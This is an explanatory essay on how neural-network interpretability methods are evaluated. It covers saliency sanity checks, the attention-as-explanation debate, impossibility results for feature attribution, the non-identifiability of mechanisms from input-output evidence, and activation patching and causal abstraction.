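Cai and colleagues mainly propose keeping the top-scored pixels, removing the rest and retraining, so that high accuracy counts in a method's favour. This also helps with redundancy, because if either "prize" or "winner" is enough for the prediction, keeping "prize" alone preserves accuracy. To stay closer to the original network, they adjust only its final layer, using a tenth of the training images, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining.

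They then ran it twice, once keeping the highest-scoring pixels and once removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be large if a method separates important pixels from unimportant ones.

| Network and images | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
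| WideResNet, small photographs | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients did best on the first three networks. Cai and colleagues treat such results as a sign that their test works, since theory had led them to expect that ranking. This argument is weak because if we trust the test for ranking integrated gradients first, we can't then use it to show that the method deserves to be first. The method also uses the same baseline as the test.

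The failure on the Swin transformer is more informative because it was unexpected. One suggested cause is cancellation. For the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the straight path from the baseline keeps the inputs equal, so the gradient is 0 throughout and both inputs score 0. Yet setting either input alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points along the path, which breaks this symmetry, raised the Swin result from 3.3 to 30.1.

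### Scrambling the weights

Another kind of test keeps the image the same and randomises the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the trained network had learned about birds.

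| Method | Change in the map when the weights were scrambled |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Large |
| GradCAM | Large |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs became unrelated to the originals |
| Gradient multiplied by input | Looked similar, but the signs became unrelated to the originals |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost none |

(GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activity maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by guided backpropagation.)

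Judging an attribution map by eye can be misleading. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of a network, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, so the image can remain visible in either map even if the gradient is noise.

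Adebayo and colleagues also explain why untrained networks can produce neat outlines. They consider a tiny network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine results around it were positive. In a uniform area, that pattern is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

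In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised the shuffled labels with over 95 percent accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated gradients maps of a handwritten zero still showed the zero clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

These experiments only test whether a map is sensitive to the weights. Passing them removes one reason to reject a method, but doesn't show that its maps are correct. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Gradients did pass, although they give the forbidden words no credit in the saturated OR filter.

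Even failure may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In a photograph of a single bird, both networks may highlight the bird simply because there is little else with edges. Adebayo and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to trust guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where its map can look right whether or not the network has learned anything. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with random networks for interpretability methods in general.)

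### The dispute over attention

Attention weights look like attribution scores that a network produces for itself. In the networks at issue here, a first stage turns each word *t* into a list of numbers *h*_t, and the attention module gives it a positive weight α_t. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its output on the weighted sum

*h* = Σ α_t *h*_t.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether a large attention weight α_t means that word *t* was responsible for the output. The tests used networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

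They first deleted each word in turn and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. The average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets and labels (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Deletion scores agreed considerably better with gradients on all but one dataset. Noise from unimportant words could have lowered the agreement with attention, but it should have affected the comparison with gradients too.

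Jain and Wallace acknowledge that deletion scores are not ground truth. In a network that behaved like the OR filter, attention divided between "prize" and "winner" would disagree with the deletion scores, and attention would be the better guide. In a more informative comparison, they replaced the first stage, which reads the text in both directions, with one that processes each word separately, and agreement with deletion rose by about 0.375 on average. In the original networks, *h*_t contains information from the words around position *t*, so a weight on that position isn't simply a weight on the word there.

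Jain and Wallace's other experiments kept every *h*_t fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output, even when the network had put most of the weight on a few words. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for answering questions). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but both gave an output of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so a heat map of either set of weights is misleading. The main exception was medical records that the network labelled as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in them were decisive.

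In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with deletion convincing but objected to the alternative weights. The network calculates its attention weights with a module trained together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace detached that module and inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

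They ran several experiments of their own. In one, they forced the weights to be equal and retrained. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one, where 1 is perfect), so changing the weights there could hardly be expected to matter. On diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked, though the weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had without the predictions changing. (*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the approach failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference.)

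Finally, they gave the various weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful to the simple network, so they contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. The network trained to use different attention made nearly the same predictions, and its weights may accurately describe its own calculation even though they are no use to the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention shouldn't be taken as the one true account of how a network links input and output.

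Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say depends on whether one wants plausible explanations or faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must judge plausibility and faithfulness separately. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they knew how the model worked they wouldn't need one. Comparing an explanation with passages that people have marked as evidence doesn't test faithfulness either, since a model can be right for reasons that no person would give.

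An explanation can also help its users without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, but none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model worked. DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this gap between usefulness and accuracy when they tested attention.

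Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that arguments from alternative models assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This can be false, since the OR filter that stops at the first match and the one that counts matches reach the same predictions in different ways. They also think it is unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

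### What a score can't tell us about nearby inputs

One negative result is much broader than a counterexample. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, consider someone who has the attribution scores for an input and wants to know what would happen if one part of it changed a little. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

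- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The problem is visible even in a model with one input, where completeness alone determines the score. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

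| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rising |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falling |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | Level |
| Falls to 0.5 at 0.75, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rising |

An input can score 1 whether the output rises, falls or stays the same as that input increases, and it can score 0 even if the output changes. Linearity extends this result to models with many inputs. Whatever a model does near the actual input, we can change its behavior further away to give the score any value.

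The theorem therefore needs a class of models flexible enough to include these bent functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Now take any rule for deciding from the scores whether a model behaves in one way or another near the input. Let its sensitivity be its lowest chance of being right about any model of one kind, and its specificity be its lowest chance for the other kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

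specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such rule can be guaranteed to beat guessing. This applies to asking whether an applicant should raise or lower some figure to get a loan, or whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Their example of the risk is a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on how patients fared.

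This is a worst-case guarantee, and training might rarely produce the models on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the scores against what happened when they changed one input by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which few people would use a heat map to study, so the results are weaker evidence about whole objects.

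The theorem shows that the scores measure something different, not that they are wrong. It also doesn't cover every kind of model. All these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

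Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to decide exactly what we want to know and run the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose we want to know whether changing an input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and that the output can't change faster than *L* times the input. The narrowest possible spike of height ε is 2ε/*L* wide, so a randomly chosen test value lands on it with probability 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* tries, the chance of having detected it is

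1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*.

With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and *L* at 1, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detecting that the output responds to the input. There are no false alarms, because the output never changes if it doesn't respond to the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection chance of over 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

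## Why input-output evidence leaves the mechanism open

Bilodeau and colleagues could propose running the model more often because their question was about its outputs. More runs can't settle every question about its mechanism, because even a record of its output for every possible input would be consistent with more than one way of calculating those outputs.

### Two networks with the same outputs

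Suppose two small networks, P and Q, each take two numbers, A and B:

P = A + ReLU(B − A)

Q = B + ReLU(A − B)

Network P sends input A directly to the output and adds a correction if input B is larger. With A at 2 and B at 5, the correction is 3 and the output is 5. With A at 5 and B at 2, the correction is 0 and the output is again 5. Network Q sends B directly and adds a correction if A is larger. Both networks therefore always output the larger of the two numbers, max(A, B). Suppose A is 1 when a message contains "prize" and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 when it contains "winner" and 0 otherwise. P and Q are then both OR filters.

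The table shows some experiments on each network when A and B are both 1. Cutting a direct route stops it from carrying its number to the output, but the correction still uses that number.

| Experiment | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route from A cut | 0 | 1 |
| Direct route from B cut | 1 | 0 |

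(P has no direct route from B and Q has none from A, so those two cuts change nothing.)

Changing the inputs never makes the networks' outputs differ, but cutting a direct route does. In P, A contributes directly to the output and also keeps the correction at 0, because B − A is 0. Setting A to 0 removes its direct contribution but raises the correction to 1, so B supplies the output instead. Cutting only the direct route leaves A in the subtraction, so the correction stays at 0 and the output falls to 0.

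B is therefore a backup in P, and A is a backup in Q. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause gives the same result. If we hold P's correction at its actual value of 0, removing A changes the output and removing B doesn't, and in Q it is the reverse. So even which *input* caused this output depends on which network produced it, and we can't determine that by experimenting on the inputs.

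A more sophisticated attribution method wouldn't help if it still used only the model's outputs. Shapley values, LIME and searches for counterfactual explanations can all work this way, and with the same settings and random draws they produce the same numbers for P and Q. Any rule for inferring the mechanism from those numbers must give the same answer for both networks, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

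Another candidate is the formula (A + B + |A − B|)/2, which also equals max(A, B). A network built on it would have two direct routes, each carrying half of the output when A and B are equal. Evidence other than outputs can sometimes narrow the choice. For example, an OR filter that stops at the first match should finish sooner than one that counts all the matches, so running time might distinguish the two. It wouldn't distinguish P from Q, which perform the same operations.

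### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues made this limitation a requirement, which they call *implementation invariance*. An attribution method must give the same scores to networks that have the same outputs on all inputs, such as P and Q.

They consider this a virtue because attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, without referring to the network's internals. They also point out that a network may have more adjustable weights than it needs, so two different settings produce the same function. Training might end at either one, depending on the random starting values. If a lender retrained its model and got the same function with different weights, every applicant would get the same decision as before, and it would be odd for the explanations to change.

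Their example of a method that breaks the requirement uses these two networks:

*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The only difference is whether the network subtracts 1 before or after the inner ReLU. That matters only when *x*₁ is below 1, and both networks then output 0 anyway. With *x*₁ at 3, *x*₂ at 1 and a baseline of 0 for both, each network outputs 1, but DeepLIFT's scores differ:

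| Method | *x*₁ in *f* | *x*₂ in *f* | *x*₁ in *g* | *x*₂ in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

Gradients pass this test because of the chain rule. Multiplying the slopes of successive steps gives the slope of the whole function, however we divide it into steps. DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of total changes from the baseline, and the chain rule doesn't hold for those ratios in general.

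DeepLIFT's scores for *g* correspond to values inside *g*, where one branch produces 2 and the other produces the 1 that *g* subtracts. But DeepLIFT's scores for *f* match none of the values inside *f*. A score can therefore depend on a network's internals without describing them, so dropping implementation invariance isn't enough to reveal a mechanism.

An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives the same scores for any two models that compute the same function, so its scores can't provide evidence about the mechanism beyond the function itself. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), which counts SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy this requirement, warns that scores might otherwise "carry information about implementation aspects such as architecture", which is the information someone investigating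 the mechanism wants.

Take A at 2 and B at 1. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0 in both networks. In Q, though, half of the output comes directly from B and the other half from the correction. B gets no credit because raising it slightly adds to the direct route exactly what it takes away from the correction. The score is right about the output, but it hides the route. (When A and B are exactly equal, max has no gradient. Software that treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0 would then give all the credit to A in P and to B in Q, which breaks the requirement by accident.)

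The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* states that integrated gradients "faithfully reflects the workings of the deep network". Since the method doesn't address the network's logic, "workings" can only mean which inputs the output depends on. In the stricter sense of faithfulness, an account that is faithful to P is unfaithful to Q.

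### What philosophers require of a mechanism

"It outputs the larger number" describes what P does, but few philosophers of science would say it describes a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from start to finish. When one neuron signals to another, for example, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include the molecules diffusing across the gap between the cells and binding to the receptors.

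In their view, a complete description of a mechanism shows how each stage brings about the next. If nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to another, part of the explanation is missing. They call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, their properties and interactions, its inputs and outputs, and its changes of state. They were writing about neurobiology and molecular biology and left open how far their account extends, but it fits P well. P subtracts, sets negative results to 0 and adds, and A enters the calculation twice. A table of P's inputs and outputs shows neither these operations nor how they are arranged.

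Carl Craver's 2007 diagram of a mechanism, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows a system's overall behaviour at the top and its organised parts and their activities below. In 2002, James Woodward had proposed conditions that are easier to turn into experiments. He required a model of a mechanism to describe organised parts, each following a rule that continues to hold when we intervene. We must be able to change one part's rule without changing the others, and the model must let us work out how the output would change if we altered a part or its input.

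P's formula meets these conditions when it describes network P. It correctly predicts that cutting the direct route from A will reduce the output from 1 to 0. Q's formula has no such route and wrongly predicts that the output will stay at 1. The bare statement that the network computes max(A, B) makes no prediction about the cut. (Damage to parts is informative here because we have two exact proposals to compare. Jonas and Kording's transistor lesions, made without one, didn't yield a description of how the chip worked.)

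Woodward's approach also explains how an input can be a cause when nobody knows the mechanism. Manipulability theories treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With B at 0, changing A from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so we know that A is a cause of the output without knowing whether the network is P or Q. When both inputs are 1, setting A to 0 has no effect, but raising it to 2 raises the output to 2, so A can still be used to change the output in one direction.

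Medicine relies on this kind of knowledge. A trial can show that penicillin cures pneumonia before anyone knows how. Machamer and colleagues would reply that the pneumonia disappears because of what the penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself. That is a reason to investigate how the drug works, but it doesn't cast doubt on the trial.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the scenes. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

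*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks produces similar false findings and that better statistics would remove only some of them. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the table illustrates them with cases like those in earlier sections.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample or random seed, or the analysis omits a needed correction | Shapley values from too few random orders |
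| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A weighted sum fitted to an OR filter |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | P and Q |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity isn't the one that the claim is about | An ablation score reported as a mechanism |

One of its experiments shows that looking inside a network doesn't automatically avoid these failures. Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations in each layer of BERT. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, which researchers might report as evidence that BERT computes sentiment there. But no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The result shows that doing better than guessing was the wrong standard,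 though it doesn't prove that training added nothing, because the later layers did show an upward trend.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, in which the evidence fits several explanations, as input-output evidence fits both P and Q. The second is overdetermination, in which more than one route inside the network is sufficient to produce the output, so an experimenter who finds one may mistake it for the whole mechanism.

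Overdetermination occurs in a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A common test of a proposed mechanism is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the outputs stay the same. In this model, either unit alone passes the test, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between the two single units, and because the units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

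Further experiments can rule out the explanations that mention only one unit. If we force the first unit to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but an explanation that mentions only the second unit predicts 0. Forcing the second unit to 1 rules out the other single-unit explanation in the same way, so only the explanation with both units still fits. Adding experiments may not shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but it can never enlarge it. In this model it was obvious which experiments to add, but the paper treats finding them in a large network, where routes may be redundant only in some contexts, as an open problem.

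It recommends restricting the permitted explanations to address underspecification and using more targeted interventions to address overdetermination. P and Q don't fit this division. They are a case of underspecification, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't help choose between them, because each is the other with A and B swapped. An intervention on an internal route distinguishes them immediately. Restricting explanations works better when the competing explanations differ in complexity, and even then it relies on the assumption that the simpler one is more likely to be right.

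### Matching claims to the causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what kind of evidence a claim needs. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

- Association: flagged messages contain "prize" more often than other messages do.
- Intervention: deleting "prize" from messages changes how many the filter flags.
- Counterfactual: this particular message would have got through without "prize".

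Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

They classify attribution methods inconsistently. They put changing a prompt and recording the new output on the second rung, but they put the ablation score for a single input on the first. They also describe the evidence from saliency maps, SHAP and LIME as associational, because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. If we are studying the model, deleting a word and running the model again is an intervention. Their reason makes more sense if the claim is about the world the data came from, which Janzing and colleagues distinguished from the inputs to a program.

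For many models, input ablation can even reach the third rung. Counterfactual claims are hard to establish about patients because we can't treat the same person again with every hidden circumstance unchanged. Joshi and colleagues therefore require a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. But a network with no random steps has no hidden circumstances. Running it on the message without "prize" shows exactly what it would have done. (If the network does use random numbers, we can reuse the same ones.)

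P and Q still agree on all three rungs as long as we change only their inputs. A claim about mechanism therefore needs experiments on the network's parts, not just a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a rung mismatch, where the evidence is of a weaker kind than the claim requires, from an identification gap, where the evidence is of the right kind but fits several answers.

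They also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of research on model internals goes beyond its evidence. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a rung to each claim's wording and a rung to its method. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5 percent were worded at a higher rung than their method supported. Most were one rung too high, and 12.4 percent were two rungs too high, such as saying that a model "encodes" something because a probe can detect it. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

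The figure depends on how one reads ordinary scientific language. "The circuit" may mean only the circuit that the researchers found, and the study scored "may encode" as if it were "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified claims where such conventions were the only source of the gap between claim and evidence, the rate fell to 47 percent. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately about the size of the gaps. The study is reasonable evidence that readers could often think a claim is stronger than its evidence supports, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong or that the researchers meant the stronger claim.

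### What input-output evidence is good for

Ablation results are still real causal effects of changing a model's input, and they can refute a proposed mechanism even though they can't single out the correct one. If someone suggests that a network adds A and B, one run with both at 1 disproves it, because the sum would be 2 and the network outputs 1. A run with A at 1 and B at 0 also rules out averaging, which would give 0.5. Any mechanism that survives must compute the right function, and that rules out most candidates.

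Input-output evidence is often enough to find a fault. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores showed that the network sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer can check the training data for questions about people called Charles and add better examples without knowing which units respond to the name. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes mislabelled photographs in which the highlighted regions were blurry shapes resembling a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner. It suggests training the network on those photographs as negative examples. The developer could then test the diagnosis by checking whether the errors stopped, without knowing the mechanism.

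Input-output evidence is enough for many audits. If changing the recorded race on an application changes a lender's decision, the applicant has grounds for complaint however the model processed that information. Two lenders whose models compute the same function treat every applicant identically, even if the models work differently inside.

Pragmatists about interpretability generalise from such cases. They judge an explanation by whether it helps with a particular task, such as predicting or controlling a model, rather than by whether it describes the one true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. It adds that usefulness also needs testing, because an explanation can score well on a practical benchmark yet do no better than one drawn from a random network. The paper accepts that a network may implement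 one particular algorithm, as realists think, but argues that realists need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it will carry over to other conditions, and that establishing this requires ruling out internal mechanisms that would pass the test but fail later. They cite probes and model edits that worked in the original experiments but failed on new data or paraphrases. The objection is strong when a model will face unfamiliar inputs. P and Q agree on every input, but real tests cover only some inputs, and two mechanisms that agree on all of those may differ on others. The objection is much weaker when an auditor has already tested the specific decisions in dispute.

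The mechanism also matters to anyone who plans to alter the network. Suppose an engineer halves the strength of the direct route in both P and Q. With A at 1 and B at 0, P outputs 0.5 while Q still outputs 1. With A at 0 and B at 1, P's output is still correct but Q outputs 0.5. The same edit breaks the two networks on different inputs, and the engineer could not have predicted from their earlier outputs which failure each would have.

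## Ablation and patching inside the model

We could distinguish P from Q by cutting a direct route because we already had a diagram of both networks. Nobody has such a diagram for a trained language model, so researchers change its internal activations a few at a time and compare the outputs.

Most of this research is on transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module then processes each token's list separately. The heads and modules add their results to a running total, and the final step calculates the prediction from it.

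### Replacing an activation

Ablating an internal unit, like ablating a pixel, requires a rule for what replaces it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common rules. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation uses its value from another input. Interchange ablation is called resample ablation when the other input is drawn at random, and usually activation patching when it is chosen to make a particular comparison.

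Suppose a unit has an activation of 12 when a model reads a true statement and 10 when it reads a false one. The model subtracts 11 and answers "true" if the result is positive. The table shows what each rule does to a true statement.

| Replacement | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean | 11 | 0 |
| Value from a false statement | 10 | −1 |

Zero ablation pushes the result towards "false" eleven times as far as a false statement would. Zero is not a neutral value for a unit whose activation is never near 0, just as black is not a neutral value for a pixel.

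Activation patching takes three steps:

1. Run the model on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
3. Compare the output with the ordinary output for the second input.

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate this with a transformer that classifies sounds. They copied the first feed-forward module's activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the label changed from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". The label also changed when they patched the second or third module instead.

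Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the "vacuum cleaner" prediction. The experiment shows that any of the three modules can supply enough information to change the label, but not whether they normally supply it independently or the later ones pass on what the earlier ones have produced.

The direction of the patch matters too. Take the earlier tiny model that copies its input to two internal units, along with a version that combines them with AND instead of OR. We patch only the first unit:

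| Patch | Output with OR | Output with AND |
|---|---|---|
| Value from input 0 into the run on input 1 | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Value from input 1 into the run on input 0 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |

Plain deletion only lets us try to break the output, while patching also lets us try to restore it. Both tests are useful because trying to break the output misses the OR unit and trying to restore it misses the AND unit.

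Each patch needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the change in an output measure *M* as

Δ*M* ≈ (∂*M*/∂*z*) · (*z*_new − *z*_old),

where *z* is the activation. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate this for every component. The estimate relies on the same straight-line assumption as Mozer and Smolensky's gates, so it can fail where the output is saturated.

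### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used patching to find where gender stereotypes affect GPT-2's predictions. They borrowed a method from medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In their analysis, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

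After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To divide this effect, let *y*(word, *z*) be the ratio when the model reads a given word and one component has the activation *z*. Then

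direct effect = *y*(man, *z* from "nurse") / *y*(nurse, *z* from "nurse") − 1

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, *z* from "man") / *y*(nurse, *z* from "nurse") − 1.

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when we change the word but hold the component fixed, and the indirect effect is the change when we patch only the component.

These two effects need not add up to the total. In the tiny OR model, raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Measured as plain differences, the direct and indirect effects through the first unit are each 1, so they add up to 2. In the AND model, both effects are 0. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total in GPT-2, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear.

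Vig and colleagues studied attention heads by patching their attention weights on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. They chose these heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. They found no such concentration in a network with random weights.

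Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the total partly because the effects of the others cancel out. Patching heads one at a time was still fairly informative here. Their separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of the effect of patching them all together, so Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

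An indirect effect measures how much influence passes through a component, but not what the component computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test a proposed account of the computation. They write down an algorithm, look for activations that might hold its intermediate values, and swap those activations between inputs. They call such a swap an interchange intervention.

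Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we propose that it adds the first two before adding the third. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the first sum is 3 and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the first sum is 9. If we replace the 3 in the first calculation with that 9, the proposed algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes this test if its output also changes from 6 to 12 when we copy the activation that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first.

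One swap is weak evidence because an activation that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second set of inputs is 4, 5 and 9 instead, the original proposal still gives 12, but the alternative gives 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs for full success.

They tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works out how matching phrases are related and combines these relations into an answer. After training on the task, BERT was right on 88 percent of new examples, compared with 46 percent for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

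Neither network could be expected to match the algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and tried swaps between all of them, a million ordered pairs for each location. They found the largest group of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. For almost every intermediate step, some location in BERT gave a sizeable group, while the groups for the LSTM were much smaller. They concluded that BERT partly follows the algorithm.

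That conclusion is reasonable for those examples. But the best location and the largest group were identified from the results of the swaps, so the test can't be used to predict which new sentences BERT will handle this way.

With a probe, Geiger and colleagues could detect the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, but with swaps they found only a few where the relation affected the answer.

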